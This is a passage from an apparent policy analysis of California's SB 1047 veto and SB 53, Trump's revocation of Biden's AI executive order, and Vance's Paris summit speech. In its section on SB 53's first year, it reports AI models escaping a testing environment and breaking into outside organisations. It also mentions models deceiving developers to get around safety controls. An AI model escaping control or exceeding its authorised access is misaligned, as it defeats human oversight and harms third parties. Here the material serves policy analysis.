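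Newsom did not mention open-source developers, the group he had singled out on stage, in his veto message. His distinction between real and hypothetical risks appears only faintly, in phrases such as "actual threats" and "demonstrable risks". Critics of the bill had used similar language. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter, warned of a "chilling effect", and the congressional Democrats had contrasted "hypothetical existential risks" with "demonstrable" ones. Such phrases are common in arguments about regulation, so the similarity does not prove that Newsom took them from either letter.

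### Lobbying and the governor's motives

Opponents of the bill hired leading lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, according to *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece in Transformer. The investor Ron Conway, who also fought the bill, was among the technology figures who had each given more than $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall campaign.

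The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024. That sum covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, so it is unclear how much was spent on this bill. Supporters of the bill also lobbied, with help from Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Hollywood celebrities.

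Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributed the veto to favours Newsom owed to donors, citing anonymous sources who had backed the bill. The donations and the donors' opposition to the bill are documented, but they don't establish why Newsom vetoed it. He had also signed a law limiting addictive social media feeds for children, despite objections from a trade group whose members include Meta and Google. It seems unlikely that he was following public opinion. Alexander cites a poll in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, and supporters and opponents had agreed on its wording.

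Newsom said that a decision like this one depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave another explanation in KQED's *California Blinks*. He said that few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry, and that with so many companies calling it dangerous, a veto may have seemed safer. On his account, Newsom was being cautious about regulation, much as the bill's supporters wanted to be cautious about AI.

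### The argument about smaller models

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his newsletter, thezvi, that if small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious response is a law that covers both. He asked whether Newsom would have been more likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold, and was sure that he would not. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, doubted that anyone in California believed the stated reason for the veto, since sparing start-ups was a good reason to focus on expensive models. Michael Cohen, another critic he quotes, added that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill was too narrow. Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill was going through the legislature, and he summed up the veto message as a complaint that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

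The best reply on Newsom's behalf is that if computing power is a poor guide to danger, a law based on it will both burden some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. If a laboratory spent $5 million training a model only on viral genomes, SB 1047 would not have covered that model, however dangerous it was, but would have covered a $150 million chatbot with no dangerous abilities. Officials could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so covering the virus model would have required a new law.

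The reply justifies a second law, or an amendment, better than it justifies a veto. Regulating large models would not have stopped the state from regulating small ones, and Newsom gave no evidence that the public would relax if only large models were regulated. His other suggestion, looking at how a system is used, does not suit the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Alexander asked what would happen if terrorists adapted a published model to make weapons. A rule about applications would apply to the terrorists, who would ignore it, but would not require the model's developer, the one party likely to obey, to check what the model could do.

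Mowshowitz also thought regulating uses would cost the industry more, because ordinary businesses would face a growing list of things their AI must and must not do. The policy writer Dean Ball shared that worry, although he was the only person Mowshowitz had found who thought Newsom's explanation was at least partly sincere. Ball pointed out that an order from Newsom already required companies bidding for state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

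### The working group and its report

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help California develop workable rules. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) names them as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He asked them to analyse, from scientific evidence, where frontier models were heading and what risks they carried. Newsom also ordered more work on AI threats to water and communications systems, under a bill he signed the same day.

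Supporters of SB 1047 distrusted the group because Li had campaigned against the bill. Alexander quoted a passage pointing out that she had founded a billion-dollar start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The group's 2025 report made recommendations on basing policy on evidence, balancing transparency against security and deciding how much regulation was appropriate. It did not conclude that the state should leave AI companies alone. When Newsom signed a new bill by Wiener, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, the group's three leaders said it moved California towards their principle of "trust but verify".

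### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

SB 53 addresses neither smaller models nor particular uses, although Newsom's 2024 letter would lead a reader to expect a law that dealt with one or the other. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in SB 1047. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

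| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Disclosure | Published safety protocol, yearly statement to the Attorney General, yearly outside audit | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, regular risk summaries to the state |
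| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, with penalties of up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million for each breach of the publication, reporting or framework rules |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No such duty |

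SB 53's revenue test gives small firms some relief that SB 1047 didn't, but the law also covers some firms that SB 1047 would have exempted. A start-up that trains its own model for $20 million, for example, is a frontier developer under SB 53 if it uses more than 10^26 operations. It must then publish a report on its model and tell the state about serious incidents. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework, and the $1 million penalties apply only to large developers.

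SB 53 is much lighter on large developers than SB 1047 would have been. It lets them write their own safety plans but requires them to publish and follow the plans, and to be truthful about doing so. SB 1047 would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its first penalty for a $100 million model could have been $10 million, while the maximum for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined that much, although fines for several violations would add up.

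The law firm Steptoe notes that lawmakers left out the shutdown duty and third-party audits that earlier proposals contained. Without audits, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It also sets a high bar for what counts as a catastrophe. According to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, a catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. SB 1047's damage threshold was $500 million.

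The size threshold in SB 53 is hard to reconcile with the veto message. If such a threshold gave false security in 2024, it did so in 2025 too. The new law required much less of companies, which suggests that the burden on the industry mattered more to Newsom than the danger of small models. But the working group may have persuaded him that the threshold was acceptable, or he may have thought that a disclosure law made no promise of safety and so could not mislead anyone. The law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year.

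Newsom was happier with the politics of SB 53. "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," he said days before signing it, according to *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025). In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he claimed that the state could protect its people while the industry continued to thrive. The headline of Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) described a law that "trades away safety and liability provisions", and Winshell attributed the weakening to industry lobbying.

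### Which companies supported it

Anthropic, which had stopped just short of endorsing SB 1047, backed SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark said that California had created "a strong framework that balances public safety with continued innovation", but he still wanted federal standards, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Meta had opposed SB 1047 but called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. Both statements are in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, which also mentions a letter of support from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups. Meta's change of position shows that it could accept a disclosure law, but not that SB 1047 would have driven the company away.

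### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation that a company had violated it came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the watchdog Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, which OpenAI had apparently not put in place.

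OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It also said it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

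One weakness of letting companies write the standard they must meet is that OpenAI could defend itself by explaining what it had meant. But outsiders noticed the problem within about a week of the release, because OpenAI's promises and safety report were both public. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the state's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027, so there are no official totals for 2026.

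That summer, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI case and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The law's definition of a reportable incident helps explain why it did not apply. It covers unauthorised access to a developer's own model weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A model that breaks into another company without injuring anyone can fall outside all of these categories.

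SB 1047 might not have made OpenAI liable either, because the bill set a high bar for critical harm. But its security and shutdown duties would have started before training began, so they would have covered models still being tested.

OpenAI then asked California for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that SB 53 require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for attempts to get past another organisation's security. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models escaping a developer's internal controls. Two years earlier, it had warned that SB 1047 would threaten California's growth.

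When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states. By October 2026 New York and Illinois also had frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If states copy one another's rules, companies have fewer differences to reconcile, which weakens the argument that state laws create a patchwork, though similar laws can still differ on deadlines and definitions.

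## The revocation of Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on models they were training with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold Wiener later used in both of his California bills. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later the White House called it "dangerous" and wrote that its requirements would "threaten American technological leadership".

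Most of the order instructed federal agencies, and only a small part placed duties on companies. The White House's description of the order is hard to judge without separating the two.

### What companies had to do

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden's executive order, begins with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Its main demand on companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents special powers over industry. Biden told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model".

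The term meant a large general-purpose model that could perform well, perhaps after easy changes, at tasks that seriously endangered national security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were a model that helps a non-expert make a biological or nuclear weapon, one that automates powerful cyberattacks, and one that escapes human control by deceiving people. A model with safeguards against these uses still counted.

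A company had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from attackers. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and what it had done about those flaws. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

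Until Commerce set its own definitions, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Running at full speed, a cluster at the 10^20 threshold would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations and about seventeen minutes to perform 10^23.

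The biological threshold was also low in dollar terms. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the price at which the two tests in SB 1047 would have coincided, then 10^23 operations cost $100,000, which a small biotechnology firm can afford. Biden's order would therefore have covered a $5 million model of viral genomes, but SB 1047 would not have. This is the best evidence that the order reached small firms, though a start-up that built an ordinary chatbot on a modest budget had nothing to report.

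Biden's order required a developer with alarming test results to report them, but nothing in the reporting section stopped the developer from releasing the model. The order did not make companies pass a test, hire an auditor or ask for permission.

Commerce used its new power to send a mandatory survey to major developers and cloud companies, and had collected the first answers by September 2024, according to a law firm's briefing, Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. That month the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. AGORA's policy database entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), describes quarterly notices from companies above the thresholds and quarterly confirmations from covered companies with nothing to report. The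 public had until 11 October to comment, according to Freshfields' *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024).

Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The rules would have bound companies only once Commerce finalized them.

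### What agencies had to do

The rest of the order mostly gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce voluntary guidelines on developing AI securely and testing it for dangerous abilities. The Department of Energy had to build tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

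The section of Biden's order on standards and testing gives the work to NIST and does not mention the US AI Safety Institute, although the Washington Times (2024) reported that Biden had signed the order to create it. Commerce set up the institute inside NIST to do much of that work. Because no clause of the order created the institute, Trump could revoke the order without closing it.

Biden gave broad instructions on civil rights. He asked the Attorney General for a report on AI in sentencing, policing and prisons, the housing department for guidance on software that screens tenants, and the labor department for guidance on hiring by federal contractors. Much of this concerned discrimination that was already illegal. The order's language was more political than its instructions. Biden wrote of his dedication to "advancing equity and civil rights" and wanted unions to have a say in how employers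 used AI.

The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. Each large agency had to have a chief AI officer and apply minimum safeguards to any system that affected people's rights or safety, such as checking it for discrimination and letting people appeal to a human. OMB also had to set conditions for AI that agencies bought. These conditions could affect a company only if it wanted to sell to the government.

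Parts of the order were meant to speed up AI. Biden discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI, asked them to recruit AI specialists faster, and set aside up to $2 million in prize money for accelerators, programmes that help start-ups grow. He also warned that dominant firms might use their control of chips, data and cloud computing against smaller competitors. His critics had a similar concern, but they expected large firms to use regulation to do this.

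### From "cancel" to "dangerous"

Trump first promised to cancel Biden's order on 2 December 2023 at a campaign event in Cedar Rapids, Iowa (Barton, 2023, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*). The Republican Party made the same promise in the platform it published on 8 July 2024 and adopted a week later. Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). On 23 January 2025 he issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which the White House summarized for the press in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025).

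| Date | Text | Word for Biden's order or AI policies | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Trump's Iowa speech | None in the quoted pledge | Government censorship using AI |
| 8 July 2024 | Republican platform | "Dangerous" | Hinders innovation and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" |
| 20 January 2025 | Order 14148 | "Harmful", for everything it revoked | Diversity programmes, the border and climate policy |
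| 23 January 2025 | Order 14179 | "Barriers" | Leadership in AI, and freedom from ideological bias |
| 23 January 2025 | Fact sheet on Order 14179 | "Dangerous" and "harmful" | Government control, and a threat to technological leadership |

Trump's reason in Iowa was free speech and had little to do with innovation. Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* quotes him promising, in one sentence, to cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". He claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had admitted to "weaponizing" AI against political speech, according to The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden’s executive order*. Trump was warning about a harm from AI and proposing a rule against it. The order was an odd target because it barely touches social media moderation.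 Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* found nothing in it on the issue beyond a push for labels and standards for AI-generated content.

By July 2024 the Republicans had changed their reason for promising to repeal the order. The platform committee put the promise under the heading "Champion Innovation", between sections on cryptocurrency and space. It echoed the Iowa speech by calling for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The committee called the order "dangerous" but did not explain whom it endangered, and it did not mention China in the passage on AI. Defense One asked the party why it wanted the order repealed and received no further explanation.

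The revocation came with no argument about AI. Biden's order was item (ggg) in Order 14148, and Trump later put the total number of revoked orders and memoranda at 78, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump did use the word "dangerous" in Order 14148, but to describe a "preferential hierarchy" that he blamed on diversity programmes.

Order 14179 is milder than either the platform or the fact sheet. In it Trump calls Biden's policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and sets a goal of "global AI dominance". The word "barriers" alone supports only the cost argument, but Trump's emphasis on keeping the lead brings in part of the race argument. He refers to the safety of AI only when citing the title of Biden's order.

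The White House fact sheet, released the same day, openly makes the danger argument. It copies part of the platform's description of Biden's order word for word ("dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI innovation and imposes"), but replaces "Radical Leftwing ideas" with "onerous and unnecessary government control", which sounds more like a complaint from business. The same sentence presents the revocation as the fulfilment of Trump's promise, so the link between the platform and the fact sheet is unusually clear. The fact sheet also credits Order 14179 with revoking Biden's order, though Trump had done that three days earlier and Order 14179 itself refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

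The fact sheet's stronger wording had no legal force. Agencies had to follow Order 14179, which refers to barriers and obstacles, while journalists tended to quote the fact sheet. For example, GovCIO's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI EO, Shifts Development to Private Sector* repeated the fact sheet's sentence about a threat to technological leadership. Neither the order nor the fact sheet makes the priority argument.

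In July 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) called Biden policies "harmful", and the action plan released that month referred to Biden's "dangerous actions".

### The case against the order

Critics gave several reasons for wanting the order revoked, some much better than others. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order would create "new, complex burdens on small businesses" and risk giving up America's technological edge to China. He did not say which small businesses would be affected or what they would have to do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was more specific. In its comment to the Commerce Department, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the proposed reporting rule's use of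 computing thresholds, as Newsom had objected to California's a few weeks earlier.

The reporting burden was small for most of the firms it covered. Before NIST finished its testing guidance, companies had to share the results of relevant tests they had already run, so the extra work was mostly paperwork. The quarterly filings would have added more, and companies might have worried that the government would leak their secrets. None of this obviously threatened the country's technological lead, and Biden's Bureau of Industry and Security defended the proposed rule as essential for "furthering America’s technological leadership".

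The legal objection to the order is stronger. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained to Defense One that Biden had claimed "so much unilateral authority" in a 110-page order and had derailed bipartisan work on a law. In R Street's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he objects to making AI law "by executive decree". Some companies and Republicans also opposed Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, which let him demand information from private companies without a new law from Congress.

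It is uncertain whether Biden kept Congress from passing an AI law. TIME counted more than 80 AI bills in Congress in July 2024 and expected few, if any, to pass soon. But because Biden acted without Congress, Trump could undo the order with one line in a long list of revocations. Thierer's complaint is about who should make the rules, so someone who wanted strict AI regulation could share it.

The charge that the order contained "Radical Leftwing ideas" probably referred to its passages on equity and labor unions. Thierer told The Washington Times that he expected Republicans to resist what he called "woke AI", meaning AI policy that prioritizes diversity, equity and inclusion. The equity and union passages were partisan in tone, and a new president had every right to drop them, but they had little to do with the reporting duties, which Trump could have kept. Ami Fields-Meyer, who worked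 on the order in Biden's White House, told TIME that it should concern every American if Trump's campaign regarded national security safeguards as radical.

### Little Tech and the Trump campaign

Andreessen Horowitz linked AI rules to the fate of start-ups while it was fighting SB 1047. *The Little Tech Agenda*, published by its founders on 5 July 2024, argued that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech", their name for technology start-ups (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They argued that once companies grow large, they "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by helping to write rules that newcomers cannot meet. They called the government's bias against start-ups a "clear and present threat" to American technology, and so to the economy, the military and the public.

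The founders were ranking threats to start-ups, so the essay makes the danger argument but not the priority argument that Andreessen had made in 2023. It does not name Biden's order. AI is one of the six grievances it lists, and the founders write that agencies are receiving permission "in real time" to do to AI what they had done to blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The others concern matters such as bank accounts, government purchasing and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains.

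Their main economic evidence is that American productivity growth is lower than it was before the 1970s. The slowdown began about 50 years before anyone regulated AI, so it isn't evidence of what AI rules would do. They also complain that regulators stop large companies from buying start-ups. A venture capital firm makes money from such sales, but each sale makes a large company larger. Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, noted that the firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees since December, most of it to one backed by the cryptocurrency industry.

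On 16 July, the day after the Republicans adopted their platform, the founders announced their support for Trump in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). Fortune reported that Horowitz read aloud the platform's promise to repeal Biden's order and said it "sounds like a good plan to me". He also said that he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. Andreessen raised China again, warning that Americans would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while other countries moved ahead.

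This shows that the founders had access to Trump and agreed with him, but not that they wrote the passage in the platform. Trump had promised seven months earlier to cancel the order, for a different reason. The platform's passage on AI does not mention start-ups, and the Little Tech essay does not use the word "dangerous". The dinner might have influenced the change of argument from censorship to innovation, but Fortune did not report when it took place or what Trump said. Elon Musk, who supported SB 1047, also endorsed Trump that month, so rich backers from the technology industry did not all want the same thing.

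JD Vance, whom Trump had just chosen as his running mate, was closer to Andreessen Horowitz. At a Senate hearing in July, he acknowledged that some uses of AI were harmful but worried that concern about them was being used to justify "preemptive overregulation attempts" that would entrench the large technology companies.

### How much the order cost companies

The order's defenders replied that it required very little of private firms. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy analyst, told Defense One that it was mostly about "information gathering" and created few new regulatory burdens. AGORA's entry on the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies it as applying mainly to the government. An unnamed person at a technology trade association expected repeal to have little effect beyond ending the reporting requirements, because many of the deadlines for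 agencies had already passed, which weakens the industry's claim that the order endangered American technology.

Some of the instructions in Biden's order could have led to requirements later. He told agencies to take steps to make security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and the cloud rules would have bound private companies too. Critics therefore had some reason to see the order as the beginning of a larger system. But they were objecting to rules that officials had not yet written, and the fact sheet describes the burden as if Biden had already imposed it.

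The defenders' argument also weakens their warnings about repeal, because if the order did little to companies, ending it could not remove much protection from the public. David Brody, a civil rights lawyer, had a better argument when he told Defense One that agencies would be "flying blind" about whether their own systems were biased. Kaushik said that without the reports, the government would not have the information to design good laws in the future.

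Polls taken around this time do not suggest that voters feared the order. Defense One reported an Ipsos poll in which more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of its initiatives, including standards and tests for safe AI. TIME reported a survey for the AI Policy Institute in which 75% of each party's supporters preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, though the question's wording favoured caution.

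### What ended and what survived

Trump's revocation immediately ended the instruction behind the reporting duty. The permanent rule was still a proposal in November 2024, when AGORA last collected a copy, and Commerce did not finish it before Biden left office. This made the rule easier for the new administration to drop. Kaushik had pointed out that an agency must go through a formal process to withdraw a final rule but can simply abandon a proposal.

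Revoking Biden's order did not cancel the final rules already issued under it. One of these applied nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes, according to Defense One. But in Order 14179, Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal of AI dominance. If agencies could not do so immediately, they had to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime.

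At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, most of the leading developers had also voluntarily agreed to share safety test information with governments. TIME therefore expected no immediate harm to national security if the reporting duty ended. Companies could drop these promises when they became inconvenient, but the promises did not depend on who was president.

Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda on federal AI, M-24-10 and M-24-18, which Government Technology describes as guidance on risk management, purchasing and governance. The replacements OMB issued in April 2025 put more emphasis on using AI quickly, but kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The administration therefore preserved much of Biden's oversight of the government's own AI systems, even though it had called the order behind that oversight dangerous.

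The AI Safety Institute lasted until June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation imposed under the guise of national security. The new center stayed inside NIST and continued to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also took on the job of resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies.

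Testing for the most serious dangers therefore continued under the renamed institute and the new administration. The institute's testing had relied on voluntary agreements under Biden too, so the main loss was the reporting requirement. From January 2025, Biden's order no longer required a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training or the results of its own tests.

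## The speeches at the Paris AI Action Summit

Three weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance made the same complaint at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in a series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park. French President Emmanuel Macron, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi also spoke. All four wanted more AI, but only Vance described regulation as a threat.

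### From "safety" to "action"

Britain called the first summit, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, governments put "innovative" and "inclusive" beside "safe" in the title of their declaration. France, which hosted the third with India as co-chair, dropped safety from the name. Introducing a report by Shivaram (2025), NPR's presenter said the summit had begun as a way to get leaders talking about AI safety and was "becoming less and less about safety".

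The organisers kept risk on the agenda but gave it less room. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes: AI that serves the public, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global AI governance. Safety fell mostly under trust. A working group on governance had met for seven months before the summit, with members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs Singh and Verdier, included safety frameworks in the group's scope, along with technical standards and ethics guidelines.

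The harms that got attention were mostly ones people already faced. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* programme had more than 100 side events on 11 February, including a business day and sessions on democracy and the environment. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Summit*, companies including Google, OpenAI and Roblox backed a new project to build free tools for detecting child sexual abuse material. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control, the main concerns at Bletchley, had no theme of their own.

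The new agenda shows that the summit series had moved away from its original subject before Vance spoke, although von der Leyen still called the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety". The agenda is not an example of the claim that caution is dangerous, since organisers can broaden a conference without believing that.

### Vance's opening

In a speech of about fifteen minutes, Vance said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, *Remarks*, 2025).

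Vance did not make any of the three arguments by drawing that contrast. He changed the subject, which a speaker can do without thinking the old subject harmful. But he did imply that leaders had to choose between safety and opportunity, which the governments at Bletchley had not believed.

Vance said that conferences on new technology are often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that no breakthrough he had encountered called so clearly for the opposite. This treats excessive caution as a fault but not a threat, so it supports only the cost argument. He then said that restricting AI's development now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations. This is an unusually broad version of the danger argument, because it applies to any restriction, not only excessive ones.

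Vance was more careful in the second of his four main points, where he said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". This also presents caution as a danger, but he qualified the warning with "excessive" and "could". Nobody favours excessive regulation, so the disagreement is about whether a particular duty, such as reporting test results, is excessive. Vance did not name any AI safety rule that was.

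### The warning to Europe

Vance gave two examples of bad regulation, both of them European laws that were not about AI safety. He objected that the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, made companies police "so-called misinformation", a complaint about free speech. He said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, left small firms with "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of huge fines, and that some blocked European users instead.

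The GDPR is the better example, because people in Europe lose a service when a firm blocks them. It supports the cost argument and the incumbent argument, but it offers little evidence of what a testing rule for frontier models would do. He never mentioned the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

Vance asked for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and urged Europeans to face the technology with optimism. He said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. "America cannot and will not accept that," he said, calling such measures a "terrible mistake" for those governments' own countries as well. The word "strangles" reflects the claim that caution is the real danger. His objection to foreign rules is closer to a trade dispute, since a government might resist foreign rules on its companies whatever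 it thought of similar rules at home.

Vance offered one piece of economic evidence. He cited an estimate that the world would spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, said more than half would probably go to the United States, and credited the country's "open regulatory environment". That may be one cause, but he had just listed others, such as American strength in chip design and algorithms.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the White House's account of Biden's order, which was in force for almost fifteen months until January. If the country kept an open environment through that period, the order cannot have done much damage to that openness.

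### "Hand-wringing about safety"

In a passage about electricity, Vance complained that friendly countries were "deindustrializing" and driving reliable power off their grids. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, adding that it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance used the race argument when he said "won". But he was calling safety worries useless here, which is a weaker charge than calling them dangerous. His main concern was energy policy, and a country can test AI models while it builds power stations.

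He made a much stronger claim a minute or so later. He said AI offered an industrial revolution on a par with the steam engine, but that it would "never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" from taking risks. This is the most extreme form of the danger argument in his statements about the economy. It is also hard to reconcile with the race argument, which assumes that when one country holds back, another goes ahead. If China would carry on regardless, overregulation in the West would change who led the revolution, not prevent it.

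### The incumbent argument in Paris

Vance then said that the people "most aggressively demanding" regulation were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage". When a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. He had made a similar point at a Senate hearing the previous July.

The question is sensible and fits any view of how dangerous AI is. An official could ask it, decide that a rule served the public, and adopt the rule. On its own, the question implies nothing beyond the cost argument.

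By 2025, the evidence that incumbents were demanding regulation was weaker than Vance suggested. Sam Altman of OpenAI had recommended licensing in 2023, which fits Vance's description well. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Adamson's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* reports that Altman dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe at the summit.

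Vance also promised that American law would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field". The phrase "little tech" recalls Andreessen Horowitz's agenda of July 2024, but other people were using it by then and Vance did not mention the firm in the speech.

### The dangers Vance accepted

Vance acknowledged that AI could be dangerous in the hands of authoritarian regimes, which he said had stolen it and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, watch their people and spread propaganda. He promised to stop adversaries from gaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Without naming China, he warned other countries against cheap cameras and 5G equipment from such regimes.

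He also promised that AI developed in America would be "free from ideological bias", and recalled image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man. He did not explain how the government would ensure this. Any method would place demands on developers, so he was less opposed to regulating AI than his attack on regulation suggested.

On jobs, he said AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings", and he criticised industry leaders who talked about the fear that it would.

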